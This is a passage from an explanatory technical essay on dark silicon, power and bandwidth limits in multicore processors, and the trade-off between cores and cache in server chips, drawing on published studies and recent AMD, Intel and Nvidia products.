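|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 nm | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 22 nm | 2.38 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 16 nm | 3.21 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 11 nm | 4.17 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
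| 8 nm | 3.85 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 1.34 | 0.84 | 0.22 |

In the roadmap scenario, the clock becomes almost four times as fast between 45 nm and 8 nm, while power per core falls by 88%. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues considered this much too optimistic and thought the conservative scenario closer to recent history. The conservative values imply that power per core falls by an average of 26% per generation, slightly more than the 23% quoted in the paper, so the same power budget could run 4.5 times as many cores at 8 nm as at 45 nm. The conservative scenario also assumes that 8 nm arrives in 2018, whereas the roadmap scenario assumes 2024.

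The core model describes how much area and power a core needs for a given speed. Earlier models had treated power as proportional to area. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues instead fitted separate curves to 20 Intel and AMD processors made at 45 nm, following the edge of the data where the most efficient designs lie:

A(q) = 0.0152q² + 0.0265q + 7.4393

P(q) = 0.0002q³ + 0.0009q² + 0.3859q − 0.0301

Here q is the performance of one core on SPEC, a standard set of test programs, A is its area in square millimetres and P is its power in watts. The area curve is a version of Pollack's rule. Doubling q from 15 to 30 raises the area from 11.3 to 21.9 mm² and the power from 6.6 to 17.8 watts, so power grows faster than area. For later generations, the team scaled the underlying data by the factors in the table and refitted the curves.

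The chip model builds on Hill and Marty, in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, who extended Amdahl's law in 2008 to chips with cores of different sizes. Their chip has room for n small cores, and the designer can spend the area of r small cores on one larger core, which by Pollack's rule is √r times as fast. If s is the serial share of a program, the speedup over one small core is as follows:

- With n/r equal cores, it is 1 / (s/√r + (1 − s)√r/n).
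- With one large core and n − r small ones, it is 1 / (s/√r + (1 − s)/(√r + n − r)).
- With small cores that can fuse into one large core for the serial part, it is 1 / (s/√r + (1 − s)/n).

Suppose the serial fraction s is 1% and the chip has room for 256 small cores. Filling it with small cores gives a speedup of 72. The best choice of r raises this to 80 with equal cores, 166 with one large core among small ones, and 223 with cores that can fuse into one, which nobody knew how to build without overhead. Much of the benefit comes from running the serial part faster, which has become hard to do in any other way. Almost ten years later, in their *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, Hill and Marty estimated that cores were about 20 times slower than they would have been if their performance had kept doubling every 18 months after 2003.

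Area is the only constraint in Hill and Marty's formulas. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues added power as a separate one, so that for equal cores

N = min(area budget ÷ A(q), power budget ÷ P(q))

The area budget is 111 mm² and the power budget is 125 watts, matching the four cores of a fast 45 nm Intel Nehalem processor without its larger caches. Both budgets stay constant through all five generations.

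Their workloads came from PARSEC, a set of parallel test programs that includes option pricing, data compression and fluid simulation. They estimated that between 75% and 99.99% of the work in each of the twelve programs could run in parallel. For each program and generation, they tried 100 core designs and added cores one at a time until the area or the power ran out, or until doubling the cores would make the program less than 10% faster. They counted any leftover core area as dark.

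A more detailed version of the model also includes cache misses and a cap on memory bandwidth. It omits the time cores spend waiting for one another. When the team compared it with measurements and simulations, it mostly predicted higher speeds than real chips reached. The projected speedups are therefore closer to upper bounds than to best guesses.

### One core from 45 nm to 8 nm

As an example, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues take a core from the Core 2 Duo T9900, an Intel laptop processor. At 45 nm it measures 22.3 mm², draws 15.63 watts and runs at 3.06 GHz. In the roadmap scenario, the same core at 8 nm measures 0.71 mm², draws 1.88 watts and runs at 11.78 GHz. The area budget of 111 mm² has room for 156 of these cores, but the power budget of 125 watts is enough to run only about 67. The remaining 57% of the core area stays dark.

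Applying the model's factors to the generations in between shows when power becomes the tighter limit:

| Process | Cores that fit by area | Cores by power, roadmap | Cores by power, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 32 nm | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| 22 nm | 21 | 15 | 15 |
| 16 nm | 39 | 21 | 21 |
| 11 nm | 83 | 32 | 28 |
| 8 nm | 156 | 67 | 36 |

Through the 32 nm generation, chip area limits the number of active cores. From 22 nm on, power is the limit, and by 8 nm the conservative scenario leaves 77% of the core area powered off.

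These results depend heavily on the fixed power budget. Raising it from 125 watts to 500 removes all the dark silicon in the roadmap scenario and nearly all of it in the conservative one. In the roadmap scenario, 500 watts could power 266 cores, but only 156 fit, and about 294 watts would run them all. In the conservative scenario, 500 watts runs 145 of the 156 cores. However, 294 watts on 111 mm² is about 265 watts per square centimetre, and Bailey puts the limit of ordinary cooling at about 150. A chip with a larger budget therefore needs better cooling or more silicon to spread the heat over.

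The number of cores that can run within a fixed power budget also depends on their clock frequency. If voltage stays constant and leakage is small, power is proportional to frequency, so all 156 cores could run within 125 watts at about 5 GHz. Together they would complete as many clock cycles per second as 67 cores at 11.78 GHz. A chip can therefore stay within its power budget by slowing all its cores instead of leaving some dark.

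### The projected speedups

Across the twelve programs, the best designs at 8 nm were on average 7.9 times as fast as the four-core baseline in the roadmap scenario and 3.7 times as fast in the conservative one, against a target of 32 times. The paper's abstract describes the first result as a "nearly 24-fold gap", but 24 is the difference between 32 and 7.9, and the ratio is about 4. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013), a revised version of the paper, likewise gives a "28-fold" gap for the conservative scenario, where the ratio is 8.6.

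The team's main estimates of dark silicon are 21% of the core area at 22 nm and more than 50% at 8 nm. Other accounts of the same work differ somewhat. *The Dark Silicon Implications for Microprocessors*, a slide deck by co-author Sankaralingam, gives 17% at 22 nm and 51% at 8 nm in the roadmap scenario, and 26% and 71% in the conservative one. In another version of the abstract, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues put the shares at 25% and over 70%. The share at 8 nm is at least half in every version.

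Chip area also counts as dark when a program can't use more cores, however much power is available. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues separated the two causes at 8 nm by relaxing one limit at a time. When they kept the 125-watt budget but assumed that programmers could make 99% of each program parallel, most programs reached a speedup of about 15 in the roadmap scenario and at most 6.3 in the conservative one. When they left the programs unchanged and raised the budget to 500 watts, eight of the twelve still had speedups of 10 or less.

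Amdahl's law explains why extra power does little for those eight. In the T9900 example, powering all 156 cores instead of 67 makes a program with 1% serial work about 50% faster, but a program with 10% serial work gains 7%. In the roadmap scenario, the best single design for the whole set of programs has 442 cores at 8 nm, but 35 cores deliver 90% of its average speedup.

Small cores reduce the power problem further. The smallest core in the data, from Intel's Atom, drew 1.89 watts at 45 nm and took up about 8 mm² by the fitted curve. In the roadmap scenario, about 450 of these cores would fit on the 8 nm chip and draw about 100 watts in total, leaving none dark. In the conservative scenario, 125 watts would run about 300, leaving a third of the area dark. For ray tracing, a graphics task that splits into a huge number of independent parts, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the best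 design had 4,864 small GPU-style cores and 8% dark silicon. The often-repeated claim that half of a chip must go dark therefore rests on an average over a particular set of programs, many of which had too little parallel work to use more cores.

Sun and Chen (2010), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's law in the multicore era*, had already objected that Hill and Marty's pessimism rests on assuming a fixed workload. Like Gustafson before them, they point to users who run larger problems on larger machines. This weakens the case against high core counts where a shortage of parallel work is the bottleneck. But it does not relax the power limit, since a chip with enough work for every core reaches its power budget sooner. Servers come close to this case because they run many independent jobs, so the power half of the model matters most for them.

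### Slower cores instead of dark ones

Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) argue in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* that designers should keep the extra cores on and lower the clock frequency a little more with each generation. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had excluded designs that lower only the frequency, because lowering the voltage as well saves more power for the same loss of speed. Sohail and colleagues reply that the voltage is already close to its minimum, below which transistors leak more and memory cells become unreliable. They argue that lowering the frequency is therefore the only option left, so the comparison should include designs that do only that.

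Lowering a core's clock speed reduces its performance less than proportionally, because main memory takes the same time to respond at any clock speed. Suppose a core at 3.2 GHz spends 80% of its time waiting for memory. At 0.89 GHz, its computing takes 3.6 times as long but its waiting doesn't change, so the whole job takes about 1.5 times as long (0.2 × 3.6 + 0.8). Power falls in proportion to the clock speed, and the power saved can run several more cores, which can all wait for memory at the same time.

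Sohail and colleagues simulated an 11 nm chip with room for 64 cores. Within the same power budget, a designer could run 16 cores at 4.16 GHz and leave 48 powered off, or run all 64 at 0.89 GHz. On programs that use memory heavily, such as databases and web servers, the 64-core design was 81% faster on average. On programs that mostly compute, the two designs performed about the same.

The simulation assumes that the number of memory channels grows from one to 16 over four generations. With eight channels, the slow cores still had a 74% advantage, and with memory that responded 30% sooner, the advantage was 63%. The comparison used simple cores that stall when data is missing. More sophisticated cores, which execute other instructions while waiting for data, reduced the advantage at 22 nm from 39% to 23%.

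A clock below 1 GHz is a serious drawback when someone is waiting for a single answer, so Sohail and colleagues also compared a compromise design with 20 cores at 2.48 GHz to one with 14 cores at 4.16 GHz. Both used the remaining area as cache. The 20-core design handled 29% more transactions, and its response times under typical load stayed within 10% of the 14-core design's. None of their designs matched a chip with unlimited power. Their argument is strongest against the idea that cores must stay off. It does little to change the projected slowdown in performance for programs that spend more time computing than waiting.

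Server chips have mostly stayed within their power budgets by running all their cores at lower clock speeds. In a 2019 talk, *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, the Stanford computer architect John Hennessy estimated that a 7 nm processor with 64 cores would need 250 watts to run them all at 4 GHz. A budget of 180 watts would run 46 cores at that speed, and 220 watts would run 56. A few months later AMD released Rome, a 7 nm processor with 64 cores and a budget of 225 watts. By Hennessy's estimate, about 57 of its cores could run at 4 GHz. AMD instead specified 2.25 GHz for all 64 under sustained load, with higher speeds when fewer cores are busy.

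Hennessy's own example from the previous generation shows the same thing. Intel's 24-core Xeon ran at 2.2 GHz within 165 watts, though a single active core could reach 3.4 GHz. Running all 24 cores at that speed would have taken 255 watts. In such chips the power limit lowers every core's clock speed, so counting permanently dark cores would not capture its effect.

Lowering the voltage together with the clock saves much more power than lowering the clock alone. In Borkar's example, four half-speed cores do twice the work of one full-speed core at the same power. This works only while the voltage can still be lowered. In the conservative scenario, voltage falls by 16% over five generations, with nearly all of the drop in the first three. Sohail and colleagues' analytical model assumes no further drop.

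### Specialised circuits

A designer can also fill the area that can't be kept powered with specialised circuits, each very efficient at one kind of work. The 2013 essay *The bright side of dark silicon* uses a rough rule in which each generation doubles the number of cores that fit but improves energy efficiency by only √2. After four generations, 16 times as many cores fit, but there is only enough power to run four times as many, a shortfall of a factor of four. If specialised circuits occupy much of the area and only those in use draw significant power, the chip can recover some of that shortfall, or more than all of it on suitable tasks.

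Specialised circuits can save a lot of energy because a general-purpose core spends most of its energy on overhead. By Hennessy's figures, when a core multiplies two 32-bit numbers, the multiplication itself uses 8% of the instruction's energy and control circuits use 60%. Pedram, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*, estimate that specialised circuits improve energy efficiency by 10 to 1,000 times for some applications, but warn against treating them as a complete solution. One reason for caution is that fetching data from a separate memory chip takes at least 350 times as much energy as the multiplication, by Hennessy's figures, and a more efficient multiplier doesn't reduce the energy used to fetch data.

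Sohail and colleagues add that specialised circuits require more design and testing, are harder to program, and would have to become more efficient with every generation to keep up. Even so, *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) still starts from dark silicon and treats specialisation as the way to keep performance growing. Specialisation works against the expected growth in core counts, because each specialised circuit takes up area that could have held more cores.

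### Larger power budgets

The 2013 version of the paper describes a constant die size and power budget as common practice, which was fair at the time. From 2005 to 2016, the highest power budget for a server processor grew at a rate that would double it in about 14 years. Since 2016 it has doubled every 5.4 years, reaching 600 watts in 2026.

Packaging made much of this possible by spreading the heat over more silicon. AMD's dual-core Opteron of 2005 drew 95 watts on 199 mm², or 48 watts per square centimetre. Its 256-core Venice draws 600 watts on an estimated 1,560 mm², or about 38 watts per square centimetre. Power rose about sixfold but silicon area rose about eightfold, so the average heat per unit of area fell. That average has risen since 2019, when it was about 22 for AMD's Rome. It also understates the heat in the cores, which run hotter than the rest of the package.

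A chip with 256 dense cores and a budget of 600 watts has 2.3 watts per core, compared with 47.5 in the 2005 Opteron. The core count rose 128-fold because power per core fell by a factor of 20 and the budget rose by a factor of 6.3. On the 2005 budget, the chip could run about 40 of the same dense cores at the same clock.

### The projections and later server chips

Intel's full-size server processors allow a rough test of the 2011 projections. The figures below show power per core, calculated as the power budget of the whole package divided by the number of cores. They also compare the reduction since 45 nm with the reduction the model projected for the nearest generation.

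| Processor | Process | Watts per core | Actual reduction since 45 nm | Conservative scenario | Roadmap scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunnington, 2008 | 45 nm | 21.7 | – | – | – |
| Ivy Bridge, 2014 | 22 nm | 10.3 | 2.1 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Broadwell, 2016 | 14 nm | 6.9 | 3.2 times | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Ice Lake, 2021 | 10 nm | 6.8 | 3.2 times | 3.4 times | 4.0 times |
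| Granite Rapids, 2024 | Intel 3 | 3.9 | 5.5 times | 4.5 times | 8.3 times |

Intel's power per core followed the conservative scenario fairly closely from one generation to the next, but each generation took longer than that scenario assumed. The timing was closer to the roadmap, which expected 11 nm in 2021 and 8 nm in 2024, the years when Intel's most comparable server processes arrived.

The comparison is rough. The table understates the improvement in efficiency, because the cores of 2024 are much more capable than those of 2008 and the package now includes memory controllers that used to sit on a separate chip. But the model assumed that clocks would rise by 34% in the conservative scenario, whereas server makers kept sustained clocks low to fit in more cores. Chips running at the projected clocks would have drawn more power per core.

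Actual core counts rose much higher than a constant power budget would have allowed. Applied to Dunnington, which has six cores and a 130-watt budget, the model's power factors give 27 cores in the conservative scenario and 50 in the roadmap scenario. Granite Rapids has 128 cores and a 500-watt budget. That is about 21 times as many cores as Dunnington, because power per core fell by a factor of 5.5 and the budget grew by a factor of 3.8.

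Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the multicore era might end at 16 nm in 2014, after nine years, if adding cores stopped being the main source of better performance. In 2013 they defined the era as the period in which core counts grow appreciably, and by that definition it has continued, at least in servers. Their physical estimates were good, but they assumed a constant power budget just before manufacturers began to raise it. They also expected smaller chips rather than chips with large dark areas. Manufacturers' small dies partly match that expectation, although the packages grew.

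Since 2019, AMD has increased the number of full-size cores per processor mostly by raising the power budget. From Rome to the full-size Turin of 2024, the number of cores doubled while the power budget rose 2.2-fold, so power per core rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9 watts. The 96-core Venice of 2026 allows 5.2 watts per core. AMD has used the better transistors to make these cores faster, which buyers who pay for software by the core may well prefer.

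Smaller cores still use less power with each generation, but the reductions differ widely between AMD and Intel. Power per core in AMD's dense processors fell from 2.8 watts in 2023 to 2.6 in 2024 and 2.3 in 2026, or 7 to 10% per generation. In Intel's efficiency-core processors, it fell by about a third, from 2.3 watts in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026. The reduction is only 17% for the 550-watt version of Intel's 288-core model, which has a higher base clock, so part of the larger saving comes from running the cores more slowly.

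If the maximum core count keeps following its trend of the past two decades, it will reach about 740 in 2030. If AMD cuts the power per dense core by 10% twice more, 740 of them would draw about 1,400 watts. If Intel cuts the power per efficiency core by a third twice more, 740 of them would draw about 540 watts, which is less than Venice draws today. To reach the lower figure, Intel would have to repeat its largest recent saving twice, and buyers would have to accept the resulting clock speed, whatever it is.

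## How chip area is divided between cores and cache

In their 2011 dark-silicon projections, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues excluded most of the cache (the second and third levels) from the area of each core, and they modelled how logic would shrink but not how cache would. On a real die, more cache means fewer slow trips to main memory but leaves less area for cores. *Cache Hierarchy Optimization* (2017) calls this division of area "a critical dilemma for the computer architect".

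A core normally has a first-level cache of tens of kilobytes, small enough to respond within a few clock cycles, and a larger, slower second-level cache. Most server processors add a third level that several cores share. A core accesses main memory only when the data it needs is in none of these caches.

### The square-root rule

The miss rate is the share of memory accesses that a cache can't serve. Engineers have long observed that it falls roughly with the square root of the cache's size:

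m = m₀ × (C/C₀)^(−1/2)

Here m₀ and m are the miss rates of caches of size C₀ and C. If 4% of accesses miss in a 1 MB cache, about 2.8% miss in a 2 MB cache and 2% in a 4 MB cache. Halving the miss rate therefore takes four times as much cache.

The rule follows from the way programs reuse data. Programs often reuse an item soon after first using it, and less often after a long interval. A larger cache keeps items for longer, so more of them are still there when the program needs them again. In *On the Nature of Cache Miss Behavior* (2008), Hartstein, Srinivasan and colleagues used the observed timing of reuse to derive exponents between −0.3 and −0.7 for the relationship between miss rate and cache size. The square root, an exponent of −0.5, is therefore typical but not universal. Quadrupling the cache removes about a third of the misses if the exponent is −0.3 and over 60% if it is −0.7.

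Individual programs may not follow the rule at all. *Exploring the Design Space of Future CMPs* (Huh, Keckler and Burger, 2001) simulated eleven programs on chip multiprocessors, an older name for multicore chips, with second-level caches from 128 KB to 1 MB. The graphics program mesa ran about equally well with every size because the data it reused fitted in the smallest cache. The compiler gcc reused about 400 KB of data, so its misses dropped sharply when the cache grew from 256 to 512 KB. Three other programs, including the speech recogniser sphinx, used far more data than any of the caches could hold, and memory accesses still slowed them down even with the largest.

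Programs that share data between cores depart from the square-root rule in another way. When one core needs a value that another has just produced, it has to fetch that value however large its own cache is. *Effect of Data Sharing on Private Cache Design in Chip Multiprocessors* (2016) therefore adds a constant to the formula to account for these misses. The constant may grow with the number of cores, because a shared value is then more likely to come from a different core.

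### The bandwidth wall

If designers double the cores on a chip and leave each core's cache unchanged, memory traffic doubles, and memory bandwidth has to double with it. *Scaling the bandwidth wall* (Rogers, Krishna and colleagues, 2009) examines how far this limits the number of cores and how much various bandwidth-saving techniques can help. The square-root rule alone gives a simple version of both answers.

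Take a chip with 8 cores and 8 units of cache, where a unit is the area of one core. Each new generation doubles the number of units that fit on the die. If the chip has N units in all and P of them are cores, N − P units are left for cache, or (N − P)/P for each core. Memory traffic is proportional to the number of cores times the miss rate:

traffic ∝ P × √(P/(N − P))

At the start, this is 8 × √(8/8) = 8. Holding it at 8 and squaring both sides gives

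P³ = 64(N − P)

The solutions in the table are rounded down to whole cores. In the last column, bandwidth can grow by 41% per generation, doubling every two generations.

| Generation | Units of area | Cores if they double | Cores at constant bandwidth | Share of area in cores, constant bandwidth | Cores if bandwidth grows 41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 8 |
| 1 | 32 | 16 | 11 | 34% | 13 |
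| 2 | 64 | 32 | 14 | 22% | 22 |
| 3 | 128 | 64 | 19 | 15% | 36 |
| 4 | 256 | 128 | 24 | 9% | 58 |

With constant bandwidth, the designer ends up with 24 cores after four generations instead of 128, on a die that is more than 90% cache. The same calculation gives 17 cores with an exponent of −0.3 and 31 with an exponent of −0.7, both still far below 128.

If bandwidth doubles with every generation, the problem disappears. The traffic limit in the first generation is then 16 instead of 8, which is exactly the traffic that 16 cores generate with their original amount of cache. A single doubling helps much less. If bandwidth stays constant after that, the fourth generation has 38 cores.

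The calculation holds the speed of each core constant, so it overestimates how many cores a chip can support if cores get faster, because faster cores request data more often. But it can also underestimate how many cores are useful. A chip with too many cores for its bandwidth still works, though each core runs more slowly, and a buyer whose programs rarely use main memory may not notice.

Server processors have so far avoided the constant-bandwidth case. Between AMD's Naples and Venice, memory bandwidth grew six- to tenfold, depending on the type of memory module, while the core count grew eightfold. But it will be hard to double the memory channels and speed up the modules that much again. According to *Pushing the Memory Bandwidth Wall with CXL-enabled Idle I/O Bandwidth Harvesting* (2025), the density of a processor's pins, its electrical contacts, has doubled only every six years, and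 power use and signal quality limit how fast each pin can carry data. At that rate, pins alone would add 26% to bandwidth every two-year generation, which gives 44 cores after four generations in the model above.

The same paper notes that designers divide the pins between memory and other devices in advance, so a program can run short of memory bandwidth while the pins for storage and networking sit idle. It proposes lending that idle capacity to memory through CXL, a standard for attaching memory and other devices to a processor. This can recover only capacity that other devices aren't using.

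### Compression, denser memory and stacking

A designer can also reduce the traffic or fit more data into the cache. In a doctoral thesis, Alameldeen (2006) explored two forms of compression. Cache compression stores data in a shorter form so the cache holds more, and link compression shortens data sent between the chip and memory. Other options are a denser type of memory cell and an extra layer of cache on top of the die.

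The figures below are rough estimates, based on the square-root rule, of how each change would affect the fourth-generation chip at constant bandwidth. Both kinds of compression are assumed to halve the size of the data.

| Change | Cores |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Cache compression | 30 |
| A second layer, used only for cache | 31 |
| Link compression | 38 |
| Cache cells four times as dense | 38 |
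| Both kinds of compression | 47 |
| All four changes | 94 |
| Cores double every generation | 128 |

Under the rule, halving the traffic on the memory link helps as much as quadrupling the cache. Link compression therefore looks better than cache compression, although a twofold saving is optimistic for data that is already compact, such as video. Either kind of compression also helps only once, because compressed data can't be compressed by the same factor again in the next generation, while every doubling of cores increases the demand for bandwidth again.

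### Two searches for the best design

Huh and colleagues made one of the first detailed attempts to find the best split between cores and cache, four years before AMD and Intel sold dual-core server chips. They assumed a 400 mm² die and four future processes, from 100 to 35 nm. They modeled a small core that started instructions in order and a large core that could reorder them to avoid waiting but took up five times the area. Each core ran its own copy of a program and had its own second-level cache. They took pin counts from the industry roadmap of the time, which projected 45 times as many transistors per pin at 35 nm as at 180 nm.

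For all eleven programs together, the best designs were as follows:

| Process | Cores, limited pins | Cache per core, limited pins | Cores, unlimited pins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nm | 18 | 128 KB | 32 |
| 70 nm | 28 | 256 KB | 66 |
| 50 nm | 23 | 1 MB | 129 |
| 35 nm | 47 | 1 MB | 262 |

With unlimited pins, the best chip in every generation had small cores with 128 KB of cache each, and the number of cores doubled each time. With limited pins, the designer had to use large cores and progressively more cache. Between 70 and 50 nm, the best number of cores fell, although the die had room for twice as much. Based on the areas in the paper, second-level cache grew from 29% of the die at 100 nm to 77% at 35 nm.

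Cache on this scale also weakens the case for small cores. At 70 nm with 128 KB of cache per core, a die could hold 65 small cores or 35 large ones. With 1 MB per core, it could hold 13 small or 11 large ones, so choosing small cores added only two cores and made each one much slower. Pollack's rule had favoured small cores because it does not account for the cache each one needs.

The results also show why the value of cache depends on whether cores share links to memory. Increasing a large core's cache from 128 KB to 1 MB made the core 52% faster on average but tripled the combined area of core and cache. If every core has its own link to memory, the extra cache isn't worth the area, because three cores with small caches fit in the same space and do more work than one with a large cache. The extra cache is worthwhile only when many cores share a few links, because each miss then delays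 the other cores too.

The figure of 47 cores reflects the three programs that were short of memory bandwidth. Huh and colleagues averaged the results with a harmonic mean, which gives the slowest programs the most weight, and they noted that these three had "heavily skewed" it. The best 35 nm chip for those three alone also had 47 cores, compared with 77 for programs that benefited from more cache and 111 for programs that mostly computed. The extra transistors gained between 100 and 35 nm raised the whole chip's output on the bandwidth-limited programs only from about two instructions per clock cycle to about three.

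*Core Count vs Cache Size for Manycore Architectures in the Cloud* (Wentzlaff, Beckmann and colleagues, 2010) examined the same question for cloud computing, where a provider runs many customers' unrelated programs on one chip. It assumed a 200 mm² die with small cores like those in a commercial 64-core chip from Tilera. Each core ran an independent program from SPEC Int 2000, the SPEC tests that work on whole numbers. From 90 to 32 nm, the area of a core without its caches halved at each of the three steps, while memory bandwidth only tripled in total, from 17.9 to 53.7 gigabytes per second.

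In their model, total output rises in proportion to the number of cores until the cores' combined requests fill the memory link. Output then stays flat, and the team counted any further cores as wasted area. The best cache is therefore the smallest one that keeps requests within the link's capacity, because it leaves the most room for cores. The team tried 177,408 cache arrangements for each program and process. Half of the table below uses SRAM for the second-level cache, and the other half uses embedded DRAM, a version of the cell found in main memory that needs about a quarter of the area but responds more slowly. The table gives output in instructions per clock cycle for the whole chip.

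| Process | SRAM: cache per core | SRAM: cores | SRAM: output | DRAM: cache per core | DRAM: cores | DRAM: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | none | 70 | 18.4 | 128 KB | 53 | 23.3 |
| 65 nm | 128 KB | 75 | 27.4 | 128 KB | 101 | 31.9 |
| 45 nm | 128 KB | 139 | 46.1 | 256 KB | 151 | 55.9 |
| 32 nm | 128 KB | 222 | 50.6 | 1 MB | 158 | 70.4 |

In the last step, from 45 to 32 nm, the best design with SRAM gained 60% more cores but only 10% more output per cycle. The best design with embedded DRAM added hardly any cores but quadrupled the cache for each, and gained 26% more output. At 32 nm, the embedded DRAM chip, with 158 cores, did 39% more work than the SRAM chip, with 222. The SRAM chip's cores averaged 0.23 instructions per cycle, although each could have completed about 1.2 without waiting for memory.

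The best split varied widely between programs, so no single number of cores is best for a chip that has to run everything. With SRAM at 32 nm, the best number was 407 for eon, which renders images, and 67 for twolf, which lays out circuits. The program mcf, which does scheduling and uses a lot of memory, ran at 3.1 instructions per cycle with 64 cores at 90 nm and only 3.2 with 132 cores at 32 nm. The best number also depended on the method of averaging. With embedded DRAM at 32 nm, it was 158 cores by the geometric mean in the table and 370 by an ordinary average.

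Both teams projected many more cores than server makers built. AMD's largest 32 nm server processor had 16. Most of the difference arose because real cores were much larger than the teams assumed, and part of the rest was due to power. Huh and colleagues left power out and warned that it might be a tighter limit than bandwidth, while Wentzlaff and colleagues considered it only in choosing a small core. But cache per core has grown, as their results suggested. Each core in a server processor now has several megabytes, whereas the best chip of 2001 would have had 128 KB per core.

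Embedded DRAM did not last as long as the 2010 results suggested. IBM used it in its server processors for several generations, then went back to SRAM when it moved to a 7 nm process. Each embedded DRAM cell needs a capacitor to hold its charge, which adds manufacturing steps that few chipmakers offer on their newest processes.

### SRAM cells have nearly stopped shrinking

The calculations so far assume that cache shrinks about as fast as cores, which was reasonable in 2010 but no longer is. TSMC's densest SRAM cell measured 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nm and 0.021 at 5 nm. The first version of its 3 nm process reduced the area by 5%, but the later N3E version went back to 0.021. At a conference in February 2025, TSMC presented a 2 nm design that stores 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, just over 10% more than at 3 nm. Intel presented a cell for its 18A process at the same conference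 that measured 0.021 square micrometres, the size TSMC had reached at 5 nm.

TSMC claims that moving from 5 nm to N3E makes logic 1.6 times as dense and a typical chip 1.3 times as dense. If logic took up half of that typical chip's area at 5 nm, the rest of the chip became only about 10% denser.

An SRAM cell is harder to shrink than logic because its transistors have to be closely matched. The cell keeps its bit during a read only if the transistors holding the bit are strong enough to resist the disturbance, and small random differences between transistors matter more as the transistors shrink. Designers also could no longer shrink the densest cells by removing fins, the vertical strips of silicon that carry the current, because at 5 nm each of the six transistors in those cells already had only one.

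Consider what this does to a die that starts with half its area in 8 cores and half in cache. Cores halve in area with each generation, cache cells do not shrink at all, and the designer keeps the amount of cache per core constant. If a core originally takes up one unit of area, then after k generations a core with its cache takes up 1/2^k + 1 units, and the die has room for

P = 16/(1/2^k + 1)

That gives 10.7 cores after one generation and 12.8 after two. The number never exceeds 16, however small the cores become, because each core still needs space for its cache.

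The designer can also change the amount of cache per core, as long as memory traffic stays within the available bandwidth. The table compares the three cases, all with SRAM cells that don't shrink.

| Generation | Constant cache per core | Constant bandwidth | Bandwidth doubles each generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 9.6 | 22.1 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 36.1 |
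| 4 | 15.1 | 9.9 | 58.7 |
| Upper limit | 16 | 10.1 | none |

If neither SRAM nor bandwidth improves, chips can gain only two extra cores, no matter how many new process generations follow. If bandwidth doubles each generation, the core count grows by about 60% per generation, and by the fourth generation each core has only about a fifth of its original cache. Fast memory can therefore substitute for cache, but it uses much more energy.

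The assumption that cells don't shrink is slightly too pessimistic, given the improvement at 2 nm. If density instead rose by 10% per generation, the figures in the first column would have no upper limit, but in the long run they too would grow by only 10% per generation. Designers can also avoid the limit on a single die by adding silicon elsewhere in the package, and they have largely done so.

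### How manufacturers have responded

These are the largest caches in several recent server processors, divided by their number of cores:

| Processor | Cores | Shared cache | Per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD "Genoa", 2022 | 96 | 384 MB | 4 MB |
| AMD "Genoa-X", stacked cache, 2023 | 96 | 1,152 MB | 12 MB |
| AMD "Bergamo", dense cores, 2023 | 128 | 256 MB | 2 MB |
| Intel "Sierra Forest", efficiency cores, 2024 | 144 | 108 MB | 0.75 MB |
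| AMD "Turin", dense cores, 2024 | 192 | 384 MB | 2 MB |
| Intel "Clearwater Forest", efficiency cores, 2026 | 288 | 576 MB | 2 MB |
| AMD "Venice", dense cores, 2026 | 256 | 1,024 MB | 4 MB |

The first chips with small cores saved area on cache as well as on the cores. Bergamo had twice as many cores on each die as Genoa but no more shared cache. That suits cloud customers whose programs need little data at a time, or so much that no cache would hold it. The newest generation has more cache per core. Venice has as much shared cache for each dense core as for each full-size one, and Clearwater Forest has nearly three times as much per core as Intel's previous chip of this type. Both companies evidently concluded that hundreds of faster cores needed more data nearby, even though SRAM had become relatively more expensive.

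At TSMC's 2 nm SRAM density, Venice's 1,024 MB of cache takes up at least 215 mm², about a seventh of the estimated 1,560 mm² of silicon in the package. The actual area is probably larger, because a large cache also needs circuits to look up addresses and move data.

Stacking lets chipmakers put cache on a separate die from the cores. In Genoa-X, AMD mounted a 64 MB cache die on top of each core die, which already had 32 MB of its own. For a desktop processor in 2024, AMD put the cache die underneath instead, so that the cores sat closer to the cooler and could run faster. Intel also puts cache underneath the cores in Clearwater Forest, in base dies made with its older Intel 3 process. SRAM shrinks so little with newer processes that using the older one adds hardly any area.

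Adding a second layer of the same size to the die in the calculation above raises the upper limit from 16 cores to 32, at constant cache per core. Going beyond 32 takes a third layer, whereas a denser process used to fit the extra cache in the same area.

GPU makers have enlarged their shared caches for a related reason. A GPU keeps thousands of small tasks in progress and switches to another when one has to wait, so it can tolerate delays in reaching memory, but it still needs enough bandwidth to supply all the tasks with data. The shared cache in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew from 6 MB in the V100 of 2017 to 40 MB in the A100 of 2020 and 50 MB in the H100 of 2022. The B200, announced in 2024 and built from two large dies, has 126 MB, which is 21 times as much as the V100 but still small compared with the AI models these GPUs run. Over half of the increase from the H100 to the B200 came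 from doubling the number of dies.

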